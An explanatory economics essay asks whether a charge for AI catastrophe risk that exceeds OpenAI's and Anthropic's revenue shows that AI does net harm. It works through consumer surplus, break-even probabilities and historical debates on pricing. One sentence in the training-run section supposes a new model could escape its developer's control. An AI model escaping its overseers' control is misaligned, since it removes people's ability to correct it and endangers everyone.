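# Consumer surplus and external benefits in comparisons of AI catastrophe charges with developer revenue

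## What are the charge and the revenue that are being compared?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build advanced AI systems and sell access to them. Many AI researchers think that these systems, or later ones, carry some chance of catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. That risk also falls on people who never buy or sell AI. Economists' standard remedy for such harm is to make the seller pay for it. A Pigouvian charge, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax or fee equal to the harm an activity imposes on people outside the transaction. For example, a chemical works that does $5 million of damage a year to fisheries downstream would pay $5 million a year, and would keep operating only if its revenue covered the charge and its other costs.

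Several writers want to apply the idea to AI. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count systemic risks from rapid frontier development, environmental pressure on local communities, and the displacement of workers and artists among the costs that AI can shift onto others. An essay in Noema recommends making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, to reduce the technology's risks while keeping its benefits. The blog post *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai* reaches a similar conclusion from a free-market position. It favors billing people who cause huge external harms, such as oil spills, and calls limited liability a subsidy to risk.

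### The charge

A charge for extinction has to be collected in advance, based on the risk, because nobody could collect it afterward. The charge equals the expected damages, which are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the money value of the loss. For example, a 1% chance of a $1 billion oil spill means expected damages of $10 million.

The money value of deaths comes from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, cautions that this method values small reductions in risk and does not put a market price on any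 particular life. Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes fines for developing dangerous AI, lists the values that US agencies use: roughly $10 million in today's money at the Environmental Protection Agency, $12.5 million at the Federal Emergency Management Agency and $13.7 million at the Department of Transportation.

If AI development carried a 0.01% (1 in 10,000) chance of human extinction each year, the expected deaths among 340 million Americans would be 34,000 a year. At $10 million a life, the expected damages would be $340 billion a year for Americans alone and $8.2 trillion a year for all 8.2 billion people. Extinction Bounties gives the $8.2 trillion figure from the same inputs, but for a single 1-in-10,000 chance rather than one that recurs annually. Both annual totals work out to a charge of $1,000 per person, because they differ only in whose lives they include.

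These two sums are the reference case from here on, and they are soft in several places:

- The 0.01% is illustrative. It makes the arithmetic easy, and it is no one's estimate. A constant annual risk of 0.01% accumulates to about 0.1% over a decade and 1% over a century, which is low by the standards of the field: in one survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.
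- The value of a life is a convention. At the Department of Transportation's figure, the American charge would be $466 billion.
- The world total applies an American value to everyone. What people pay for safety rises with their income, and analysts often use lower values for poorer countries. At a worldwide average of $2 million, a number picked only to show the effect, the $8.2 trillion would shrink to $1.6 trillion.
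- Only people now alive count. Any weight on future generations would push both totals up, possibly by a great deal.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made a closely related calculation in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. American GDP per head was about $85,000, so avoiding that risk is worth more than everything the country produces in a year.

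Jones points out that income is an annual number, while the $100,000 is based on the value of all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more. His 1% is also a risk that the world runs only once, at some point in the next decade or two. He estimates that the sum, spread over that time, could justify an annual investment of 5–10% of income.

A charge for a one-off risk should likewise not be compared with a single year of revenue. The reference case avoids this problem because both the risk and the sales recur every year. Its annual risk is also much lower than in Jones's case, where 1% over 10 to 20 years is 0.05–0.1% a year, five to ten times the reference probability. At Jones's probability, the yearly charge for American lives alone would be $1.7–3.4 trillion.

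Jones's headline results concern a different quantity, the budget for making AI safer. In his model the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where δ is the risk, v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth around 180 years of consumption. With a cautious 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 1.8%, and so the budget should be nearly 2% of GDP. A fuller calibration gives 15.8%. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs, as he told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school, the average was slightly more than 8%, but in about a third of the scenarios the right budget was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did not work.

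The term η has no counterpart in a Pigouvian charge. If safety spending achieved nothing, Jones's budget would drop to zero and the charge in the reference case would still be $340 billion. So his percentages of GDP are not estimates of the charge, although his $100,000 is built in exactly the same way. Nor do they bear on whether to stop, since he takes it as given that someone will develop AI. (He had asked how much risk faster growth might justify in a separate model of 2024.)

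### The revenue

Revenue is the money a seller takes in. For example, a million subscribers at $20 a month bring in $240 million a year. For AI developers, the press mostly quotes a run rate, or annualized revenue, which is the recent pace of sales extended to twelve months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) explicitly distinguishes this from revenue already booked for a completed year.

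Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its figures now come from its own prospectus. Its revenue run rate was $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and the evidence for its revenue is weaker. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that its run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (The Standard, *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*).

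Booked revenue is lower. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The OpenAI figure again comes from an unnamed source.

| Amount per year | |
|---|---|
| Charge, American lives only | $340 billion |
| Charge, all lives at the American value | $8,200 billion |
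| Anthropic, run rate at end of October 2026 | $81 billion |
| OpenAI, run rate at end of November 2026 | $50 billion |
| Both run rates together | $131 billion |
| Both firms' third-quarter revenue, times four | $108 billion |

On the run rates, the American charge is 2.6 times what the two firms earn together and the world charge is about 63 times.

The $131 billion is a rough total because the firms count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). If the 0.01% is meant to cover the whole industry, the comparison should also include the AI revenue of Google, Meta and xAI, which build frontier models too.

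The revenue total is also growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The American charge is 74 times that figure but only about four times the company's run rate ten months later, so any ratio of charge to revenue should include a date.

Revenue also differs from benefit. Suppose a user pays $20 a month for a chatbot and would have paid up to $50 (all numbers in this example are invented). Her consumer surplus, the most she would pay minus what she does pay, is $30. The developer spends an extra $8 on computing to serve her, so its producer surplus, revenue minus the avoidable cost of supply, is $12. She uses the chatbot to fix a bug in free software, which saves strangers who run the software time worth $5 to them. That $5 is an external benefit, a gain to someone other than the buyer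 or seller that the price does not reflect. The three gains total $47, compared with revenue of $20.

Of the three, only producer surplus shows up much in company accounts, and even that takes work to find. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million, according to the filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026). These losses don't show that producer surplus is negative, because operating expenses include items unrelated to serving the quarter's customers. Anthropic's include $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations, and without those and stock-based pay the company had a margin of 15%. Still, both firms' producer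 surplus must be well below their revenue, since supplying the product takes a great deal of computing.

Consumer surplus does not appear in the accounts, and economists usually estimate it by asking people how much money they would want to go without a product. There is some indication in Anthropic's filing of how it changes. Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. For usage that customers would have bought anyway, that money is a transfer from Anthropic to its customers. Revenue fell and consumer surplus rose by the same amount, while the product remained as useful as before.

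### The inference and the break-even probability

The inference to be tested is that if a correct charge for the risk exceeds everything the developer earns, the activity does more harm than good and should stop.

There is a reasonable argument for comparing the charge with revenue. A firm that had to pay for all the harm it does, and could not do so from its revenue, would close. A Pigouvian charge is meant to make private decisions reflect social costs, so the closures it causes should be the right ones. Without the charge, we have no reason to expect developers to stop on their own. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that the personal cost of taking such a risk can be small compared with the personal benefit, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future. In the reference case, a founder who values their own life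 at $10 million bears $1,000 a year of the expected damages.

It is hard to find anyone who defends the inference in print in this form. Nottingham's *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* reports a suggestion that comes close to its premise. A law student who works on making AI companies bear their external costs suggested to her that they buy insurance out of their profits, "which ideally reflect value provided to society". If profits did measure that value, a company unable to afford the premium would be providing too little of it to justify the risk, and the inference would follow. Nottingham doubted that insurance could handle costs on the scale of extinction.

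Even at odds of one in a million, the formula in Extinction Bounties gives $82 billion, about equal to Anthropic's run rate. The site calls its sums "far too large to impose on people, or even entire companies" and concludes that much smaller fines, on the order of $1 million per person per day, would be enough to deter. It does not compare the sums with what developers earn or with what their products are worth.

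A formula makes the inference easier to examine. The break-even probability is the catastrophe probability at which expected damages equal the benefits counted:

p* = B / (N × V)

Here B is the benefits per year, N the number of people at risk and V the value per life. Expected damages exceed the benefits counted in B when the true annual risk is above p*. N and B have to cover the same group of people. Counting the whole world's lives but only America's gains would make any activity look worse than it is, and counting only American lives but the whole world's gains would make it look better. If American lives are valued at $10 million each, every $100 billion of annual benefit raises p* by about 0.003 percentage points, and p* reaches 0.01% when the benefits come to $1,000 a year per American.

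The inference amounts to substituting revenue for B. If B is $131 billion, p* is 0.0039% a year (about 1 in 26,000) when only American lives are counted and 0.00016% (about 1 in 630,000) when all lives are counted. The reference risk of 1 in 10,000 is higher than both.

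## Does a charge above revenue show that the activity is harmful?

It does not, because revenue is the wrong number to put in for benefits. Whether an activity does more good than harm depends on its net value to everyone it affects:

net value = consumer surplus + producer surplus + external benefits − expected damages

This is the welfare test, and an activity is harmful on balance if the result is negative. The sum leaves out the charge because it is a transfer. When a developer pays the government $1 billion, the developer loses that amount and the government gains it. The sum includes the damages once, whether or not anyone pays for them.

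The sum also leaves out revenue. Revenue understated the value created in the chatbot example, but it can also overstate it, because it includes money the seller spends on chips, electricity and staff, all of which have other uses. Suppose a firm spends $19 to supply something and sells it for $20 to a customer who would have paid up to $21. The firm takes in $20, but the sale creates only $2 of value ($21 minus $19).

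### When the damage is fixed

Suppose the demand for an AI service is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. The buyer who values the service most would pay almost 100 for a unit, the next buyer slightly less, and the hundredth would pay nothing. The service costs nothing to supply and has no external benefits. A single firm sells it and charges everyone the same price.

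The firm's revenue is (100 − Q) × Q, which is highest at 50 units. At that quantity, the price is 50 and revenue is 2,500. Customers' gains range from almost 50, for the customer who values the service most, to zero. The average gain is 25, so consumer surplus is 1,250. The total value of the service is 3,750.

Now suppose that offering the service causes expected damages of 3,000, however many people use it. A charge of 3,000 is more than the firm earns, so the firm closes. But closing it gives up 3,750 of value to avoid 3,000 of expected damage, which leaves society 750 worse off.

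If the damage is 4,000, the service is harmful at the monopoly price, where it is worth only 3,750. At a price of zero, people would use 100 units worth 5,000 in total, which is more than the damage.

| | Monopoly price (50) | Price of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Units used | 50 | 100 |
| Revenue | 2,500 | 0 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Total value | 3,750 | 5,000 |
| Net value if damage is 3,000 | +750 | +2,000 |
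| Net value if damage is 4,000 | −250 | +1,000 |

How far revenue falls short of total value depends on the demand curve. For a monopolist with no production costs and a straight-line demand curve, total value is 1.5 times revenue. Giving the service away would raise total value to only twice the monopolist's revenue. The American charge in the reference case is 2.6 times the combined revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, so if AI fit this model, the charge would exceed total value in either case.

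That multiple is unreliable for two reasons. First, competition between the firms can lower prices. At a price of 20 in the same example, revenue would be 1,600 and total value 4,800, or three times as much. Second, real demand curves are rarely straight. If every 1% rise in price cut sales by 1.25%, consumer surplus alone would be four times revenue. Company accounts don't show which demand curve a firm faces.

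### When the damage grows with use

Now suppose each unit used causes damage of 60, and several competing firms supply the service for free. People use 100 units, which are worth 5,000 to them and cause 6,000 in damage. The service is harmful on balance and the charge exceeds revenue, which is zero, so the case for a ban looks strong.

A charge of 60 a unit gives a better result than a ban. The firms have no profits to pay it from, so the price rises to 60 and only people who value the service at 60 or more keep buying. Their 40 units are worth 3,200 to them and do 2,400 of damage, so the service now has a net value of 800. The other 60 units, each of which did more damage than it was worth to its user, are no longer sold.

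After the change, customers pay 2,400 and the charge is 2,400. In this case the charge can't exceed revenue, because the price has risen to include it. The original comparison compared a charge based on today's level of use with revenue at today's price, although the charge would change both use and price.

How much of a charge is passed on in the price depends on the market. Competing firms with constant costs pass on all of it. If the cost of each extra unit rises with output, the price rises by less than the charge and sellers bear the rest. A monopolist in the example would pass on half, raising its price from 50 to 80, and use would fall to 20 units. That is too few, which is one reason to consider a lower charge where a seller has market power.

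Jules Dupuit, a French engineer, described how a tax affects buyers in *On the Measurement of the Utility of Public Works* (1844). In his example, a tax of 5 sous raises the price of a bottle of wine from 10 sous to 15. Rich drinkers who value the bottle at 30 sous still buy it. People who would have paid between 10 and 14 go without, and those who would have paid only 4 or 6 would not have bought it even without the tax. Dupuit added that the price rises by the full tax only once the tax has been in place long enough to reduce wine production.

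### When the activity is a single training run

A new AI model starts with a training run, months of computing that largely determine what the model can do. Some of the danger may come from creating the model, for instance because it could escape its developer's control or thieves could copy it. That part of the risk is the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million later use the model, so a charge equal to it would not vary with sales.

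A fixed charge of this kind doesn't change the monopolist's best price. If it owes 3,000 and goes ahead with the run, it still does best by charging 50, because it would lose 500 at that price and more at any other. It can't cut the most harmful part of its output, as a firm facing a per-unit charge would, so it can only pay the charge or cancel the run. When the damage is 3,000 it cancels, which leaves society 750 worse off.

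Actual AI risk is probably a mixture of the two. The chance that someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon presumably rises with the number of users. A training run is also more divisible than it looks, since a developer can train a smaller model, wait, or pay for safeguards. Suppose safeguards that cost 400 would cut the damage from 3,000 to 1,500, and the charge fell with it. The firm would buy them, make a profit of 600 and stay open, and the service would have a net value of 1,850. A flat fee of 3,000 on every training run, safe or not, would give the firm no reason to buy the safeguards.

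### Industries that do more damage than the value they add

Some industries cause air pollution damage that exceeds a standard measure of their output. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) estimates this damage for each of about 820 American industries.

They began with 2002 emissions from 10,000 sources covering the contiguous United States. For each source and each of six pollutants, they added one ton to a computer model of the nation's air and recalculated the total harm to health, crops, timber, buildings, visibility and recreation. The increase in harm was the damage per ton, which they multiplied by the tons emitted. They valued deaths using a $6 million value of a statistical life, reduced for older people because they have fewer years left.

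They then compared each industry's damage with its value added, which is the value of its output minus what it buys from other industries. For a power station, this means subtracting the cost of fuel but not wages. Value added is therefore smaller than revenue, so damage is more likely to exceed it.

Total damage came to $184 billion a year. In seven industries the damage was clearly larger than the value added:

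| Industry | Damage per year ($ billion) | Damage ÷ value added, at $6 million a life | At $2 million | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid waste combustion | 4.9 | 6.72 | 2.31 | 11.01 |
| Oil-fired power | 1.8 | 5.13 | 1.77 | 8.25 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.69 | 1.64 | 7.63 |
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 3.63 |
| Stone quarrying | 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.76 | 2.98 |
| Marinas | 2.2 | 1.51 | 0.53 | 2.46 |
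| Other petroleum and coal products | 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.48 | 2.20 |

Coal power did the most damage by far, and nearly all of it came from early deaths. The ratios, like the AI charge, are sensitive to how deaths are valued. At $2 million a life, the ratios for four of the seven industries, including coal, fall below 1. Counting deaths at all ages equally raises coal's ratio to 5.6.

If a charge above revenue showed that an activity was harmful, these figures would imply that Americans should have shut their sewage works and coal plants. The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the study calls that reading "not the correct interpretation", and Muller and colleagues give several reasons.

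The ratios of damage to value added use prices from when the industries did not pay for their pollution. If firms had to pay, they would produce less and charge more. Coal plants did 2.8 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, while the average household paid 8.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the full 2.8 cents had been added to bills, the price would have risen by only a third, and most households would presumably have kept buying electricity. So an industry's damage can be more than twice its value added and still be well below what its customers pay.

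**The industries could pollute less.** Sulfur dioxide caused most of the damage from coal. The government capped emissions and let power plants trade permits, but it set the cap too high. At most plants, one more ton did more damage than the price of a permit, which measures what it would have cost to avoid that ton. Muller and colleagues estimate that an efficient cap would reduce the damage by about $30 billion a year. That would leave roughly $23 billion in damage, close to the industry's value added of $24 billion before any rise in electricity prices.

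**Value added leaves out much of an activity's benefit.** National accounts value sewage treatment at the fees people pay, which may be far less than clean water is worth to them. The study counted the air pollution from sewage plants but not the water pollution the plants prevent. More generally, the accounts value every unit of a good at its market price, so they exclude consumer surplus.

Muller and colleagues argued that if the planners of sewage works ignore air pollution, they will build too much capacity, however valuable the service is. A ratio above 1 indicates that one more unit of output, produced in the same way, would cost society more than it brings in. Muller and colleagues concluded that many of the industries were probably underregulated.

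The points about prices and missing value also apply to AI. It is less certain that the point about cleaner production does, because coal plants could install sulfur-removing equipment at a known price, but nobody knows what it would cost to halve the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### The problem of fixed costs

A fixed charge for risk is, to a firm, like any other large cost that doesn't depend on sales. Economists have argued since the 19th century about whether a business that can't cover such costs should exist.

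Some engineers had reasoned that France's roads were worth 500 million francs because the French paid that much each year to use them. Dupuit pointed out that, by the same reasoning, better carriages that halved the cost of transport would make the roads half as useful. The 500 million was only a lower limit on the roads' value.

His main example was a footbridge that people cross 2,080,000 times a year when it is free. By asking how many crossings each small increase in the toll would prevent, he worked out that the free bridge was worth 102,000 francs a year. A toll of 5 centimes would divide that sum into three parts:

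- 38,500 francs for the toll collector
- 27,500 francs of consumer surplus for the people who still cross
- 36,000 francs lost, from 1,310,000 crossings that no longer happen

On Dupuit's figures, no single toll on the bridge raises more than about 38,700 francs a year. Dupuit gave no figure for interest and upkeep, but if they cost 60,000 francs a year, no company would build the bridge, even though it would be worth 66,000 francs a year with the toll and 102,000 without it. The bridge would produce no net benefit only if its costs reached 102,000 francs a year.

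A seller can close some of the gap between revenue and value to users by charging people different prices. Dupuit described merchants who took goods from a single barrel and sold them as fine, very fine and superfine, each at its own price. If a seller could charge every customer the most they would pay, revenue would equal the whole value to users. Comparing the charge with revenue would then be much closer to the welfare test, though it would still leave out external benefits and the cost of supply.

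In *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation and of Railway and Utility Rates* (1938), the American economist Harold Hotelling argued that prices should equal marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. One more crossing of a bridge costs almost nothing to supply, so he regarded the new toll bridges around New York as a step backward. He proposed that taxes on incomes, inheritances and land pay the fixed costs of bridges, railways and power plants. He rejected the common assumption that "every tub must stand on its own bottom", meaning that each industry must cover all its costs from its own sales. Closing an AI developer because its revenue can't cover the charge applies the same assumption, with catastrophe risk counted among the costs.

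Hotelling credited the core of his argument to Dupuit, although Ekelund argues in *Jules Dupuit and the Early Theory of Marginal Cost Pricing* that economists have often misunderstood Dupuit's role. Dupuit wanted bridge tolls that would do as much good as possible while still paying for upkeep and interest, and he did not conclude that bridges should be free.

The proposal set off a debate that Frischmann and Hogendorn (2015), in *Retrospectives*, date from 1938 to 1950. The proposal's best-known critic was Ronald Coase, whose 1946 article "The Marginal Cost Controversy" gave the debate its name, according to Essential Scholars (2023). Coase objected partly because it is hard to find out whether customers value a service at its full cost if they don't pay that cost. He preferred a fixed access fee plus a low price for each use, which lets a seller recover its fixed costs without discouraging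 use.

Coase's point is the best defense of using revenue. Sales are strong evidence that people value a product, while estimates of consumer surplus depend on surveys and assumptions. But this only makes revenue a well-supported lower limit on the value users get, before subtracting costs, so a charge above revenue doesn't settle whether the activity is harmful.

In the 1970s, Michael Spence, another American economist, extended the problem from public works to ordinary products. A firm deciding whether to launch a product compares the fixed cost with the revenue it expects and ignores the surplus its customers would enjoy, so some worthwhile products never appear. The bias is worst for products with a few very keen users, because a single price captures little of what those users would pay.

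Revenue can also overstate a developer's contribution to society. Mankiw and Whinston explain in *Free entry and social inefficiency* that a new firm that causes its rivals to cut their output gains more than society does, because it takes some of its sales from them. Suppose a second firm enters the AI market in the first example, and each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's. The price falls from 50 to about 33, and each firm earns about 1,111. But the new firm adds only 694 to the total value of the service, which rises from 3,750 to 4,444. If its entry also caused a fixed damage of 900, it could pay a charge of 900 and still make a profit while leaving society worse off. A developer's ability to pay its charge therefore does not show that its work is worth the risk.

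### When the inference holds

When an activity's damages exceed its total value at every feasible scale and price, the charge is above revenue and the activity is harmful. In the fixed-damage example, this happens once the damage passes 5,000, the most the service can be worth. In the per-unit example, the threshold is 100 a unit, the most any buyer would pay.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as feasible. A price of zero is feasible only if someone else will pay for the service. Safer ways of providing the service must also count. For example, a service worth 5,000 that does 6,000 of damage is not worth having at any price. But if safeguards costing 400 would halve the damage, total costs would be 3,400 and the service would be worth having.

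In the reference case, even if all of the two firms' $131 billion in sales came from Americans and cost nothing to earn, consumer surplus and external benefits would have to add at least $209 billion a year for AI to pass the welfare test. For the whole world, the figure is about $8.1 trillion.

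## Which benefits may be set against expected catastrophe damages?

For AI to pass the welfare test in the reference case, its benefits to Americans, minus the cost of supply, must come to at least $340 billion a year. Not every gain that people credit to AI can go toward that total. A gain counts only if it passes five tests:

- It is a real gain and not a transfer.
- Nothing else in the sum already includes it.
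- People would lose it if the activity stopped.
- It reaches the same people as the damages, over the same period.
- The sum also subtracts the activity's other harms.

These tests are mostly standard practice in cost-benefit analysis. The US government's version is Circular A-4, in which the White House's budget office (OMB) explains how agencies should weigh a regulation's effects. OMB replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, but the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed it to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

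A companion document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending. OMB revised it along similar lines in 2023. Robinson, who commented on the drafts of both documents, notes that the revised A-94 was still in place when she wrote. An agency restricting AI might therefore have to follow different guidance from one spending money to make it safer.

### Real gains, counted once

Suppose a scientist uses a chatbot to polish a grant application and wins $50,000 that would otherwise have gone to a rival. The rival's loss offsets her $50,000 gain, so the only real gains are the time she saved and any improvement in the research. The wages that developers pay their engineers don't count as a benefit either, because they are part of the cost of supply.

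The 2003 circular uses house prices to illustrate double counting. When a regulation cleans up a town's air, people's health improves, and house prices rise because buyers want to live there. An analyst who adds the rise in house prices to the value of better health may count the same improvement twice.

The benefits of AI are also easy to count twice. A law firm might pay up to $1 million a year for a research tool because the tool saves it $1 million of lawyers' time. The firm's consumer surplus already reflects that saving, so the saved time isn't an additional benefit. Estimates of what society gains from innovation usually include the gains to users, so adding consumer surplus to them would count those gains twice.

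### Other harms and side benefits

Under the 2003 circular, agencies should consider a rule's "ancillary benefits" and "countervailing risks" as well as its direct effects. In the circular's example, fuel-economy standards for light trucks reduce refinery emissions because the trucks burn less fuel, but the standards may also make the trucks less safe. Agencies should hold evidence on side effects to the same standard as evidence on direct effects.

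Anyone who counts AI's side benefits, such as free software with fewer bugs, must also count its side harms, such as pollution from the power plants that supply data centers. Some harms are partly transfers. If AI halves the price of translation, the income a translator loses on work she still does is a gain to her customers. But if she spends six months looking for another job, that time is a real loss.

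A rule that stopped AI would also prevent the pollution AI causes, but could push users toward less careful developers abroad.

### What people would use instead

Suppose a model is worth 100 a year to its users, the next best model would be worth 90 to them, and both cost the same to supply. If the first model disappears, its users switch to the second and lose 10. The other 90 can't count as a benefit of the first model, because users would get that much anyway.

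The size of the loss depends on how much the policy stops:

| What stops | What users fall back on | Value of the fallback | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The rival model | 90 | 10 |
| All of this year's models | Last year's models | 70 | 30 |
| All AI | Search engines, older software, other people | 40 | 60 |

A survey that asks people how much money they would accept to give up AI altogether measures the benefit in the last row. Its result would greatly overstate what they would lose if a single company closed.

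The same reasoning applies to damages, because a rival who would supply the benefit may also create the risk. Suppose the first model causes expected damages of 20 a year. If it disappeared, the rival's model would cause 18 of those 20 instead. Stopping the first model would lose 10 of benefits and avoid only 2 of damages, leaving society 8 worse off. An analyst who compared the loss of 10 with the full 20 would wrongly conclude that stopping the model was worthwhile.

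If the rival is more careful and would cause damages of only 5, stopping the first model avoids 15 and is worthwhile after all.

Developers sometimes argue that if they stopped, someone less careful would take their place. That may be true, but a developer who makes this argument should also accept that rivals would provide most of its product's value anyway. The argument is weaker against a charge on the whole industry, because rivals would have to pay too. It still has force if the charge applies in only one country.

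### Stopping, delaying and switching to a safer design

Many people want to delay AI or develop it more safely, and these policies give up much less of its benefit than a permanent ban, which few people propose.

Suppose a new model would be worth 30 a year more than what people already have, and would carry a one-off risk with expected damages of 200. At an interest rate of 3%, 30 a year forever is worth 1,000 today. The table compares five choices, ignoring interest over the single year of delay:

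| Choice | Benefits | Expected damages | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, and cut the risk by a quarter | 970 | 150 | 820 |
| Wait a year, and learn nothing | 970 | 200 | 770 |
| Release a safer model, worth 26 a year | 867 | 50 | 817 |

Releasing the model now is much better than never releasing it, but it isn't the best choice. In judging a one-year delay, the benefit to count is 30, not 1,000. For the same reason, an estimate of what users would lose from a four-month delay is a poor guide to what they would lose if AI stopped for good.

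Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. If a year of safety research reduced the damages by less than 30, it would be better to release the model now.

Benefits and damages must also cover the same period. Comparing a single year's benefit of 30 with the one-off damage of 200 would make the model look very harmful.

### Whose gains and losses count?

Under the 2003 circular, agencies should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects on other countries separately. The 2023 version gave agencies more freedom to include people abroad in the main analysis. The Biden administration's estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide had already included harm to foreigners. Viscusi, a Vanderbilt University economist who reviewed the 2023 draft, recommended that agencies report domestic benefits whenever they report global ones.

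The choice of which benefits to count can reverse the result. Suppose AI brings a net benefit of $1,500 a year to each American and $100 a year to everyone else, before subtracting catastrophe damages. The reference risk costs each American $1,000 a year, so AI passes the welfare test for Americans by $170 billion a year.

If we include the other 7.86 billion people and value their lives at $2 million each, the risk costs each of them $200 a year, twice what they gain. Worldwide, benefits are about $1.3 trillion and damages about $1.9 trillion, so damages exceed benefits by roughly $600 billion. Both calculations are correct. Americans gain much more per person in this example, but everyone shares the risk.

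### What present citizens would pay

Some people think the case for preventing catastrophes depends on caring about foreigners or distant generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that it doesn't. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI, and they count only what Americans would pay for their own safety. The argument has five steps:

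1. A package of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It would cut the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. If the catastrophe kills 5 billion people out of 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
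3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Governments discount the future, meaning that they count later benefits for less than immediate ones. If all the benefits come at the end of the decade and the discount rate is 7% a year, they are worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

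With deliberately cautious inputs (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The first step is the weakest because nobody has measured how far such a package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that 0.1 points is a low threshold that the measures plausibly meet. The argument also concerns spending, and at most $10 billion of the package is for AI.

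Still, the method also works for a charge if the benefits people lose from having less AI replace the government's budget. Shulman and Thornley take their figure for AI from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk at 10% over a century. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 0.1% a year, ten times the reference case. Assuming, as they do, that a catastrophe would kill 5 in 9 people, and valuing each life at $10 million, the American charge would be about $2 trillion a year.

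The method also limits how much caution is justified. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of useful products and cures. Citizens may reasonably refuse to give up these benefits for a tiny reduction in risk.

### When future generations count too

Extinction could deprive people not yet born of their entire lives, but they could also gain from AI, since they would inherit whatever it makes possible. An analyst who counts their losses as catastrophe damages must also count their gains as benefits, and vice versa.

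Suppose humanity has a million years left if it avoids extinction, and each year is worth 1 without advanced AI and 2 with it. Building AI now is then worth 2 million, minus the chance that it kills everyone first. The two ways of avoiding the risk come out very differently:

- **Never building AI** gives up half of the total, so it is worthwhile only if AI has more than a 50% chance of causing extinction.
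- **Waiting a year** gives up only 1 out of 2 million, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 1 in 2 million.

Counting future generations as both possible victims and beneficiaries strengthens the case for delay and weakens the case for a permanent ban. Counting only their possible losses would make almost any risk look intolerable, while almost any delay would look too harmful if only their benefits were counted.

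This example gives the distant future full weight, and discounting would remove most of that weight. A benefit a century from now counts for about 5% of its size at a discount rate of 3% a year, and 0.1% at 7%. Many people also deny that it is a great loss if future people never exist.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy built on the enormous value of future generations would demand sacrifices that voters wouldn't accept. They propose that governments instead count what present citizens would pay, out of moral concern, to protect the future. The Justice Department's analysis of a disability regulation offers a precedent, since it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

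If Americans would each pay $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, about half a percent of the American charge in the reference case. The $5 is only an illustration. Shulman and Thornley have in mind protections such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization.

A common objection to counting altruism is that people who care about others' benefits also care about others' costs, and the two cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not have to pay for the refuges we build. That reply is weaker for a ban on AI, because much of the loss from going without AI would fall on future people.

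### People who never agreed to the risk

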